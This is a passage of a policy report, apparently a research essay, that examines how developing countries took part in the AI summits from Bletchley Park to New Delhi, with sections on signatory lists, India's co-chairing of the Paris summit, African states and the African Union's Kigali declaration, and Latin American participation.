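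The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a French version with the same date, lists Estonia once and includes Cambodia. The Canadian government's English copy matches it. Both lists support the figure of 58, which The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reported at the time. The mistake in the first copy does not change the world total, but anyone who relied on that copy would have counted three Southeast Asian signatories instead of four.

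The two versions also differ on organisations. The first English list has 15 entries after the countries, including UNESCO, the OECD, the company Hugging Face and the Latin American Association on Internet. The French list keeps only the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60, which matches the "60 signatories so far" in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*.

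Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a higher total of 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. That total may include governments that joined later, as happened in New Delhi, or it may be wrong. The table uses 58 because that is the number of countries whose names can be checked.

### Attending without signing

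At Bletchley Park, attending was almost the same as signing. The declaration ends with a list of the "countries represented", and the British government treated every country on it as having endorsed the text.

The difference between attending and signing was clearer in Seoul. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and according to the British government China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but China is not on the list of countries whose ministers agreed the statement that day.

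The gap was much larger in Paris. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit statement, and 58 countries signed it, so more than 40 attended without endorsing the summit's main text. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that Australia joined "over 90 other countries". Even by that lower count, more than 30 did not sign.

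The French hosts' figure of 100 counts the home countries of everyone present, including company staff, academics and campaigners. A country could therefore be included because one of its researchers spoke on a panel, even if its government sent nobody. The statement does not name the countries, so readers cannot tell from it how many African or Asian governments were in Paris.

More than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi and 90 have signed, a much smaller gap than in Paris. This is partly because the United States and the United Kingdom signed this time, and partly because India kept collecting endorsements after the summit. A late endorsement shows that a government accepts the text, but does not prove that it sent anyone to the summit.

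These differences especially affect claims about developing countries. The lists of signatories are better evidence than a total such as "more than 100 countries took part", because they can be checked name by name. Such a total makes a summit sound nearly universal, and readers may assume that most of the countries counted are poor. The lists probably understate how many developing countries attended, however, especially in Paris.

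### What a longer list is worth

The number of signatories depends first on which countries the host invites. Senegal and Peru, for example, could not have signed the Bletchley Declaration even if they had wanted to, because they were not invited. The rise from nine signatories to 36 is good evidence that later hosts opened the summits to more developing countries, but weak evidence that those countries became more interested in AI, since most had not been invited before.

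Hosts also benefit when more countries sign. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) stressed that the signatories came from "across the globe including Africa, the Middle East, and Asia" and named Kenya and Nigeria among its nine examples. India's official release called 88 endorsements a "broad-based global consensus". A small developing country's signature helps the host make such claims, whether or not the country gets anything in return.

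The texts are voluntary, so signing them commits a country to little. This is especially true of the New Delhi declaration, whose signatories mostly "take note of" the frameworks it mentions, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that the frameworks exist without adopting them. Suriname's signature on the declaration therefore does not commit it to the summit's charter on spreading access to AI, or entitle it to any computing power.

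The range of governments that signed the New Delhi text suggests that it contains little they disagree on. The United States, Cuba and Iran all signed, as did Russia and Ukraine. Governments this far apart can agree on a broad statement that AI should benefit everyone, but they would be much less likely to agree on who should pay for data centres in poor countries or which models are too dangerous to release. A host that wants many signatures has a reason to leave such questions out, so the number of signatures may rise because the text covers less.

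Still, signing is useful to a country because its officials can quote the declaration later when they ask a donor for training or a company for better terms. This may be the most practical result so far for the 24 states that first signed in New Delhi, but it depends on their officials having time to follow up.

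## India as co-chair of the 2025 Paris summit

In February 2025 India became the first developing country to share the presidency of an AI summit. Modi gave the opening speech in Paris as co-chair, and by the end of the summit India was set to host the next one. India's influence on the statement governments agreed in Paris is much less certain, because the text was nearly finished a week before Modi spoke and the published versions do not show who proposed which passage.

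### Why France shared the chair

France and India were already close partners. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Modi was guest of honour at France's Bastille Day in 2023 and that Macron was chief guest at India's Republic Day six months later. In July 2023 the Indian IT ministry and the French economy ministry signed a digital cooperation agreement covering AI, high-performance computing and digital public infrastructure, India's term for state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange.

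AI was a small part of the relationship between India and France. The two leaders' joint statement after the summit (Embassy of India in Paris, 2025) also covers submarines, nuclear reactors and French support for a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said it was "only natural" for countries that worked together on space, defence and nuclear power to do so on AI (Daily Excelsior, *AI Action Summit adds yet another aspect to growing India-France strategic partnership*).

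Sharing the chair also helped France answer a criticism of Bletchley Park. According to Ray, critics complained that Global South representation there was "symbolic at best", and Paris tried to address this. Macron himself put more weight on India's size and power than on its place among the poorer countries that Britain had left out. IANS's *PM Modi to attend AI Summit in France on Feb 10-11* reports that he told French ambassadors in January 2025 that he wanted a dialogue "with all powers on AI", and that he named the United States, China, India and the Gulf states as having a key role.

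The two governments also wanted to rely less on American and Chinese companies. In an interview quoted in Tiwari's *A 'Third Way' in AI Innovation*, Macron said that France and India should have their own language models and data centres, and should work with the United States and China but "depend on no one". He praised India for training more than a million engineers a year. Ray adds that competition authorities in both countries were worried about the power of a few large technology firms, and that a new US export framework ranked India below the closest US allies. Openly released models appealed to both governments because French and Indian developers could build on them instead of starting from scratch.

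Neither country was close to independence, however. In his speech on the first day of the summit, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron celebrated €109 billion of private investment in France, some of it foreign, and welcomed American companies. India was courting the same companies. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, describes an Indian government that wants strategic autonomy but depends on those firms for critical infrastructure.

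### The invitation and the work of a co-chair

Modi agreed to attend the summit about two months before he was announced as co-chair. He met Macron in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024 and welcomed the plan for an "AI Action Summit", according to the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister meets with President of France* (2024). The next day Macron said Modi had confirmed he would come, as The Connexion's *Trump and Musk invited to an AI summit in France, says Macron* reported. In December the French presidency said it was working "very closely" with India, one of 90 countries it had invited, according to Lokmat Times' *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024).

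The French minister Clara Chappaz said on 15 January 2025 that India would co-chair the summit, according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). On 24 January, India's foreign ministry confirmed that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair and said "we have accepted the invitation", according to NDTV's *PM Modi To Participate As Co-Chair At AI Summit In France* (2025). The governments may have agreed on this privately earlier, but India's role was public for less than four weeks before the summit opened.

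By then France had set up the steering committee and the working groups, which covered the future of work, safety and security, AI for public benefit, and innovation and culture. India took an active part in the groups, according to Sinha (2025) in the Tech Policy Press article *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*.

*India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, published by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, is the fullest Indian account of the preparations and describes two meetings. Officials and experts held the first behind closed doors in Bengaluru on 25 January, with 90 minutes to discuss a "roadmap" for the summit. Their agenda included common terms for AI risks, self-regulation by companies, a database of AI incidents, and wider access to data and computing capacity. The second meeting took place at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, on the evening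 of 10 February. By then the summit had begun and EU governments had approved the statement, so the meeting came too late to affect the text.

Modi's most visible work as co-chair came on 11 February. According to the Indian Prime Minister's Office, he and Macron chaired the plenary session together, and Macron invited him to give the opening address. Modi also spoke at the end and offered to host the next summit.

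### Modi's two addresses

In the opening address, which the Indian Prime Minister's Office published in full, Modi argued that governing AI includes promoting innovation and "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", as well as managing risks. He said the Global South was where computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking. The table lists his claims on these four subjects, and on open source and jobs.

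| Subject | What Modi said the world needed | What he said about India |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More capacity in the Global South, and models that need fewer resources | A public-private scheme gives start-ups and researchers affordable computing power |
| Talent | More skilled people in the Global South, and countries pooling their talent | India has one of the world's largest pools of AI talent |
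| Data | Good datasets, free from bias | India has "unlocked the power of data" through its own data-sharing framework |
| Finance | More money in the Global South, and pooled resources | No offer of money |
| Open source | Open-source systems that increase trust and transparency | Its digital public infrastructure runs on an open, accessible network |
| Jobs | Investment in training and retraining, since technology changes work rather than ending it | No specific programme |

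Modi used the example of an image generator to explain biased data. He said that if it were asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it would probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He also asked for clean energy and smaller, more efficient models, pointing out that the human brain uses less power than most light bulbs.

He raised concerns about cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes. Near the end, he addressed the fear of machines more intelligent than people in two sentences, saying that only humans hold the key to their shared future. He did not mention testing the most advanced models, a central subject at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

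Modi's opening address contains no sum of money, no deadline and no request to a particular government or company. It has much more detail on India's achievements, including its digital systems for 1.4 billion people and its plan for a large language model suited to the country's diversity. Modi offered to share this experience with others but named no other developing country.

Modi's closing remarks, also published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, are a few sentences long but more specific. He welcomed the new AI foundation and a council on sustainable AI, and promised India's full support. He also asked for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments linked to the OECD, to become "truly global" and pay more attention to the Global South's needs. This was the only change to an existing institution that he requested in either speech. India knew the partnership well, having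 hosted one of its ministerial meetings.

### The draft and the final statement

The summit statement was well advanced before the leaders arrived. On 2 December 2024, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate, and the Commission showed them several drafts before submitting a "final version" on 4 February 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2025). Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a leaked draft of 30 January already had the final title and barely mentioned AI risks. Modi's speech on 11 February therefore cannot have shaped the text, though Indian officials may have influenced it earlier.

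The Council secretariat sent EU delegations the Élysée's draft on 7 February. Apart from the list of signatories, the draft differs from the Élysée's final text in four places.

| Passage | Draft of 7 February | Final text of 11 February | Link to India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" | None |
| Founders of the platform for public interest AI | Unnamed "founding members" | A footnote names Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India | India is one of nine |
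| "Multistakeholder dialogues" on AI governance | No footnote | A footnote adds "in line with" the World Summit on the Information Society | Unknown |
| Existing work on AI governance | Participants "worked towards a mapping" of it | Participants take note of discussions in international forums | Unknown |

The only late change that clearly involves India is the addition of its name to the list of founders. This shows that India joined the platform, as four other developing countries did, but it doesn't show that India proposed the passage.

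The footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process from the early 2000s, ties the word "multistakeholder" to language that UN members had already accepted. A government wary of giving companies and campaigners an equal say might have asked for the footnote. India could have done so, but China and Brazil also signed the statement and are just as plausible. The reason for dropping the "mapping" is also unclear. The new wording commits governments to less, since they no longer say they have worked on a map of who governs what.

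The draft of 7 February already contained the passages that best fit India's position, including those on reducing digital divides, helping developing countries build AI capacity, supporting digital public goods and avoiding concentrated markets. India probably welcomed all of them, but many other governments would have too, and AI in the public interest was one of France's own themes. The reference to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an agreement on development finance, seems more likely to have come from France, although Modi endorsed the pact's principles in his joint statement with Macron.

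The summit's final statement omits several of Modi's terms and requests. He spoke of "open-source systems", while the statement refers to "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", which lets each government set limits. The statement does not mention digital public infrastructure, the policy India promotes most. It also leaves the Global Partnership on AI out of its long list of existing initiatives.

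The public record shows Austria's part in the drafting more clearly than India's, although India may have had more influence. The register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a document of 31 January containing Austria's comments on the text. The Indian account of the two roundtables summarises themes and outcomes but does not give any proposed wording.

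### Two readings of India's influence

Ray argues that the summit showed countries of the Global South to be "architects of the emerging AI order", citing India's role as co-chair, the commitments to open-source development, and the new initiatives. Current AI, the public interest fund that Macron announced in Paris, had backers in India, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. But Ray does not identify any part of the summit that India or another developing country designed rather than supported. She also writes that a summit's success depends on the host's commitment, resources and priorities. France hosted the Paris summit, so her point suggests that India would have more power once it hosted its own.

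Sinha was less impressed, calling Modi's opening address "extremely generic" and writing that even the Indian press had not covered how India's interests were represented. The text of the address largely supports him, although the closing request about the Global Partnership on AI was specific. The lack of press coverage is weaker evidence for his criticism, because diplomats often work without publicity and Sinha himself says that India was active in the working groups.

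He also argues that the move from safety to innovation suited the Indian government, which regulates AI lightly even in health care and facial recognition, because a summit about investment and access would let it avoid questions about weak protection of rights. Later Indian policy fits this argument. Deshmukh and colleagues quote national guidelines under which regulators should "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". Even if India had this motive, the shortage of computing power it raised was a real problem for developing countries.

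France, rather than India, started the move away from safety. The summit was already called the "AI Action Summit" in November 2024, two months before the announcement that India would co-chair it, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* treats the change of name as an early sign of the shift. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Paris as a chance for Macron to present his own "third way" between the United States and China. The new agenda also suited India, and KrASIA, a business news site, noted that Modi's remarks on innovation echoed French and EU positions.

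Sinha's reading therefore fits the evidence from Paris better. Ray was right that the role mattered, but its clearest benefit to India was the chance to run the next summit.

### From Paris to New Delhi

Macron's office confirmed India as the next host the same day Modi offered to host, Odisha Bytes reported. Indian officials first planned the summit for later in 2025 but held it in February 2026. In January 2026 Macron described his coming trip to New Delhi as a chance to "follow up" on the Paris summit he had co-chaired with Modi, according to IANS's *French President Emmanuel Macron to visit India for AI Impact Summit* (2026).

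Much of the New Delhi programme developed themes from Modi's Paris speech. He had called for democratising technology, retraining workers and making AI more efficient, and India created working groups on AI resources, human capital and efficiency. Indian officials also made the economic case more forcefully. In September 2025, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South, including India, to become rich "before they grow old", according to another Atlantic Council article.

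Sinha had expected Modi's government to use the summit to promote its digital public infrastructure, as it had during India's 2023 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also saw holding the summit in a country with many languages as an opportunity to draw attention to how poorly AI handles most of them. A month before the summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether the interest in languages would support local alternatives or help large companies sell existing models to more people.

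### Whether India spoke for others

Indian officials said openly that they were representing the Global South. Krishnan told reporters in Paris that India had been "speaking up for the Global South" since its G20 presidency, according to LatestLY (2025). He cited the African Union's entry into the G20 and India's cooperation agreements with 17 countries, and promised that the South would be "adequately represented" at the next summit. The African Union's entry is his best evidence, because it gave African governments a lasting seat at the G20.

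However, India had no mandate from other developing countries in Paris. Macron chose it as co-chair, and the listed participants in the Bengaluru roundtable came only from the Indian and French sides. No other South Asian government signed the Paris statement.

India's most specific benefits from the summit were bilateral. The Indian account lists an agreement to host ten Indian start-ups at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris, and plans for a joint research centre in digital sciences. Modi and Macron also launched a French-Indian roadmap on AI. These are normal results of a state visit, but they did not benefit other developing countries, such as Kenya or Bangladesh.

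India may also compete with other developing countries. Deshmukh and colleagues note that India promotes itself as the "use case capital" of AI, the place to find practical applications, while Rwanda and Nigeria offer themselves as "scaling hubs" where companies can expand projects. All three want investment from many of the same firms and funders. India exports software platforms to other countries in the Global South, so its offer to share its experience could both help a poorer government and win business for Indian suppliers.

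In Paris, India raised needs that many poorer countries share, particularly for computing power, data and skills, but it arguably spoke mainly for itself. As host of the next summit, it gave some of those countries a more direct role as co-chairs of the working groups. Krishnan also announced in New Delhi that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other countries of the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. Governments that accept the offer can judge India's claim to leadership by the computing power they receive and what India charges for it.

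## African states and the African Union

No African government has hosted or co-chaired one of the AI summits. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories at the first two summits, and 12 African states signed in New Delhi. Yet 52 African states signed their own declaration in Kigali in April 2025, so a simple lack of interest in AI cannot explain the small numbers at the AI summits.

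### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Nigeria and Rwanda sent their technology ministers, Bosun Tijani and Paula Ingabire, to the Bletchley Park summit. Britain had called the summit to discuss severe dangers from AI, but Tijani began with the benefits. He said AI could create "ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence", and that countries also had to keep its development safe, ethical and inclusive, according to *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*, an article by the technology news site Condia. The article does not name a Kenyan delegate.

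The same three governments endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa joined them in Paris. The Seoul and Paris texts list governments but not their representatives, so they show little about how senior the African delegates were.

### Why the same three countries recur

Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya were all among the top ten African governments in an AI readiness ranking cited by Condia. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and set aside about $76.5 million to implement it over five years. Nigeria had promised a national strategy and opened a grant scheme for 45 start-ups and researchers. Kenya had no strategy, but two months before the summit its government had barred Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, from signing up new users while officials investigated how it handled data.

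Britain invited Rwanda but not South Africa or Egypt, which have larger AI industries, so readiness cannot be the whole explanation for its choices. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of African AI start-up funding in early 2025, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025).

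The Indian analyst Vikramaditya Shrivastava complains in Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Revolution Is Reshaping the World* that a few English-speaking states often stand in for the whole continent. The lists of signatories largely support his complaint. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda belong to the Commonwealth, as do Britain and India. Eight of the Commonwealth's 21 African members signed in New Delhi, compared with four of the other 33 African states. Mozambique is the only Portuguese-speaking African country to have signed any of the summit texts, and Angola, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia have signed none.

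Host countries seem to attract signatures from states they already have ties with. French is widely used in three of the four African states that first signed in Paris (Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal), but most French-speaking African governments did not sign there.

Many governments were also poorly prepared. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, counts just over 20 African countries with a national AI strategy or policy framework. A ministry without one has no agreed position to compare with a host's draft, so it must work out what it wants under a deadline.

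Shrivastava also blames African leaders, saying they rarely demand a place at the summits. This is unfair to the leaders Britain left out in 2023, since no rule gave them a right to attend. The criticism is more reasonable for those absent from the New Delhi summit, which was open to far more countries.

### What the African Union brings and lacks

The African Union (AU) had no AI strategy when the first two summits took place. Its Executive Council, a body of foreign ministers, adopted one in Accra on 18–19 July 2024, according to the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). UNESCO gave technical support, and experts from member states and regional bodies contributed. The strategy focuses on using AI for development, building skills and infrastructure, limiting risks and attracting investment.

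The African Union's AI strategy gave African governments a common document that a summit host could cite. The Paris statement, as published by the Élysée, lists the strategy among existing international initiatives, alongside the work of the OECD and the G7. The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat in Addis Ababa, also endorsed the statement.

The AU's seat at the G20 gives it a firmer position there than at the AI summits. Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, told a G20 meeting on AI in Cape Town that the seat was "not courtesy" and that the AU was responsible for "co-authoring outcomes" (Haddadi, in *Keynote Statement*). At an AI summit, the AU can help write the outcome only if the host includes it in the drafting.

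The African Union's main weakness is that it has no agreed negotiating position. Two months after the New Delhi summit, the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals mainly with conflict, was still asking the AU Commission to finish a Common African Position on AI. According to the Council's *Communiqué* (2026), the position will cover peace, security, democracy and development, so it may not settle what African delegates should ask for at a summit on, say, access to computing power. The Council also wanted "coordinated positions" in global rule-making and a network of national AI centres to help Africa present a shared position.

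According to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), African states will keep negotiating individually with the dominant powers unless they have a binding common framework based on the AU strategy. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) warns of fragmented policy within the AU because different parts of the organisation run their own AI initiatives, and calls for a single framework. Regional groups are also developing AI policy. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that East African ministers had a draft regional strategy before them in November 2026.

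The Commission also appears to be short of specialists. It needed UNESCO's help with the strategy, and the African Union Peace and Security Council has told it to explore setting up a centre of excellence to strengthen its technical expertise and policy coordination. In February 2026 the AU's leaders named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as political champion for AI and digital health, but his appointment does not settle what positions he should advocate at a summit.

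Ethiopia signed the New Delhi declaration a few days later, but the AU did not. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists the EU among the signatories, so the AU's status as an organisation did not prevent it from signing.

### The Kigali summit and its declaration

Rwanda's technology ministry and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology policy centre in Kigali, hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo spoke on a panel with Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, and Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the chairperson of the AU Commission, according to the African Union (2025).

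The main result of the Global AI Summit on Africa was its *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 52 states, the AU and the Smart Africa alliance signed it. The list of signatories does not include Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of Congo. TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa's AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025) reported that Smart Africa, the Kigali centre and a company called Qhala coordinated the text, and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch.

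The signatories promised computing infrastructure under African control in every region of the continent, shared African datasets, new university courses, and "Africa-first" purchasing of AI. They endorsed an African scientific panel on AI and an Africa AI Council. They also said a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money.

The declaration does not name a contributor to the fund or set a date. African AI companies raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Okolo, and the planned fund is more than 4,000 times as large. In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the AU Commission to speed up the creation of "an African Fund for AI". The Council did not say whether it meant the Kigali fund, but a year after the summit the AU still had no such fund in operation.

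The Africa AI Council has made more progress. The AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, co-chair the Smart Africa committee that oversees it. A month after the summit, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) found that the Council had no published agenda. By December 2026 it had working groups on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, matching the declaration's six main themes.

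On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and its partner, the Digital Impact Alliance, launched an AI Leaders Collective to support these groups. Officials, researchers and company leaders will work in short "sprints", each on one question from a working group, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The organisers have not given dates for the first sprints or explained how they will choose participants. Twenty months after Kigali, the Council has a structure and a way of working, but the launch announcement reported no completed work by the groups.

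Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the Council to set up a group on AI safety and security to agree an African position and represent it abroad. None of the Council's six groups is dedicated to that subject, though the governance group could take it on. The Council's design favours economic development, which was its founders' stated aim.

The Kigali process also depends partly on outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is one of the partners that helped develop the Council's strategy and run its secretariat. Okolo warns that international declarations and donors can lead African governments to build their policies around the priorities of foreign companies and funders. An African venue reduces this risk, but foreign money can still influence which projects go ahead.

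The Kigali signatories took account of the Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris summits but did not agree on what to ask for at the next one. Ten months later, African governments went to the New Delhi summit with a continental strategy and a nearly unanimous declaration, but they still had no common list of requests.

### African delegations in New Delhi

The most critical African account of the New Delhi summit is by Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, a Ugandan digital rights organisation. She describes a "stark representation gap". By her count, two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo, and 11 African countries endorsed the declaration. She adds that African academics, campaigners and business leaders had little part in the high-level sessions.

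Some of Nalwoga's figures need correcting. Mauritius sent its prime minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, and Seychelles its vice-president, Sebastien Pillay, according to *Africa stakes its claim in the global AI race* in African Business. Neither is a head of state. The article also names a fifth minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni of Morocco. The Indian ministry lists 12 African signatories, not 11. Nalwoga says 92 countries attended, which matches the number of signatories, including organisations.

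These corrections do not weaken her argument much. Without the two heads of state, the African presence was less senior than she thought, and 42 African countries still did not sign, with 12 signatories instead of 11.

African officials who attended the India AI Impact Summit were more positive. Irene Karungi Sekitoleko, an infrastructure engineer at Uganda's technology ministry, wanted to learn how India expands local projects and to find partners to help with limited computing power. Maxwell Ababio of Ghana's Data Protection Commission saw "a clear appetite for deeper collaboration", according to ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit*. Both had practical reasons to attend, because Ghana was finishing a national AI strategy and Uganda was writing rules for AI.

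Start-ups from Nigeria, South Africa, Zimbabwe and Zambia showed products for banking, farming, health and African languages. African Business argues that many of these products suit places with weak infrastructure and little money, and so could sell well in other developing countries. It also reports that Uganda sent 13 people from public institutions, universities and companies.

African Business concludes that Africa now has "a seat at the global AI table" and is starting to use it, but its evidence supports only the narrower claim that African officials and companies made useful contacts. It does not identify any passage in the declaration that an African delegation secured, or any contract that a start-up won. Nalwoga was judging political influence, while African Business was mostly interested in trade, so their assessments of the week may both be correct.

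Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe had officials or start-ups at the New Delhi summit but did not sign the declaration. Togo sent a minister and did not sign either. The list of signatories therefore understates how many African countries were represented at the summit.

### Why so few African states signed

Nalwoga suggests that India consulted African governments too little, or that the summit's agenda did not match their priorities. Each explanation has limited support in the record.

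African states held four of the 13 co-chair posts in the preparatory groups, so India did consult some of them. Nigeria held a post but did not sign, while Botswana, Gambia and Mozambique signed without holding one. Poor consultation may still explain why some of the 50 African governments that were not co-chairs did not sign. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU officials received a revised draft with the number of participating countries still blank. India may have sent drafts directly to African capitals, but there is no sign that the AU organised a similar review.

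The case for mismatched priorities can be tested by comparing the New Delhi text with what 52 African governments had endorsed in Kigali.

| Subject | Africa Declaration, April 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Sovereign infrastructure in every region and affordable access for universities and start-ups | Recognises the importance of affordable access and takes note of a voluntary charter |
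| Skills | AI education at all levels and stronger PhD programmes | Takes note of voluntary principles on reskilling and a guide to workforce development |
| Data | Shared African datasets, with rules on privacy and security | No mention |
| Money | A $60 billion fund | No fund |
| Purchasing | Preference for African AI | No mention |
| Energy | Data centres with minimal carbon emissions | Energy-efficient AI, with voluntary principles |

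The two texts cover many of the same subjects, and nothing in the New Delhi text contradicts the African one. The largest gap is on data. The AU strategy and the Kigali declaration both treat control over African data as important, but the word "data" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. African governments could reasonably have thought the New Delhi text had too little substance to be worth much effort, but most of them probably had little to object to in it.

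Cost probably reduced the number and seniority of delegates. Nalwoga mentions that money for regularly attending international meetings is limited. But cost does not explain the missing signatures well, because a government can endorse a text without travelling. Gambia and Mozambique, two of the world's poorest countries, signed, while Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, did not.

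The timing also gave African presidents and AI officials who attended the AU's annual summit a reason to skip New Delhi. The AU summit took place in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February, and the New Delhi summit opened the next day. The AU said it had also planned to hold its next high-level meeting on AI during its summit.

But the clash cannot explain why some governments never signed. India delayed the declaration by a day to "maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), and kept the list open afterwards. African governments could have signed in the extra time, but none of the late signatories that IANS named was African.

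African governments do take an interest in some non-binding texts. Forty-one states signed the Kigali declaration but did not sign in New Delhi, although both texts are non-binding. They may care less about a general text from a foreign host than about one that offers them a fund and a continental council.

The most likely explanation for most of the missing signatures is that no African body was collecting them. African organisations coordinated the Kigali text, and nearly every government signed it. In New Delhi, each government had to examine and approve the declaration on its own, often without a national strategy or many specialists. EU members had officials in Brussels to circulate drafts, and all 27 signed. This explanation fits the pattern better than cost or disagreement does, but it is an inference that only records from African ministries could confirm.

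### Nigeria and South Africa

Neither Nigeria nor South Africa appears to have given an official reason for its absence from the New Delhi list. Both had signed in Paris and Kigali, and start-ups from both countries exhibited at the summit.

South Africa could also pursue its aims through the G20, whose presidency it held in 2025. According to ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, it worked with the AU to get *ubuntu*, an African idea that people exist through one another, into the leaders' final text. Officials who had negotiated that text as hosts may have seen less value in signing India's. But their success at the G20 does not show that they decided against signing, and a country can easily use both forums.

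Nigeria's absence is harder to explain, because its government knew the process well and had early access as a co-chair. The government may have given its approval too late, changed its priorities or objected to the wording.

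## Latin American, South Asian and Southeast Asian states

States in Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia have signed AI summit declarations individually, and no regional body of their governments has endorsed one. Brazil has argued most forcefully for a different way of governing AI, Chile has signed more consistently, and Singapore has had better access than any of its neighbours. India was the only South Asian signatory until it hosted a summit.

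### Brazil, Chile and Mexico

Chile has signed at all four summits, Brazil at all but Seoul, and Mexico at all but Bletchley Park.

Records of who took part in the Seoul summit are inconsistent. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, none of them Latin American. Yet Chile and Mexico endorsed the ministers' statement, as did six other governments missing from the list, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. A Korean report carried in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) put the number of countries represented at 19, compared with the 27 that endorsed the statement. Some of the eight may have followed the meeting online or approved the wording from home. In a submission to the UN's disarmament office, Chile lists Seoul among the summits it took part in and presents its participation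 as part of its support for ethical and responsible technology.

Brazil probably chose not to attend the Seoul summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers used the same invitation list as for Bletchley Park, where Brazil had been a guest, though they must have added at least Mexico. Brazil was chairing the G20 that year and had made AI governance one of its main subjects, so its officials already had a forum where they set the agenda. That may be why they skipped Seoul, but the Brazilian government does not seem to have given a reason.

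At a panel on governance in Paris, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, warned that AI left without controls "in the hands of a few actors" could seriously harm democracies, according to O Mundo Diplomático. He asked for an international process with adequate representation of developing countries. The Paris statement matched his position fairly well, since the text published by the Élysée reaffirmed the participants' commitment to a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the United Nations. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that, five months after the summit, Brazil used its chairmanship of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to obtain a separate leaders' declaration on AI.

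Chile has tried to lead Latin America on AI. According to its Ministry of Science, it published a national AI policy in 2021, two years before the first summit. In October 2023 its science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, brought Latin American governments to Santiago to agree on "a common voice" about AI. She wanted to work out how to represent the region in global talks, "hopefully from Chile", La Región Hoy reported. At the Paris summit, Chile was the only Latin American founder of the platform for public interest AI.

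Mexico has signed as often as Brazil but has had a smaller role. It was not a founder of the Paris platform, and India made Brazil, but not Mexico, a co-chair of a working group.

### What Lula argued in New Delhi

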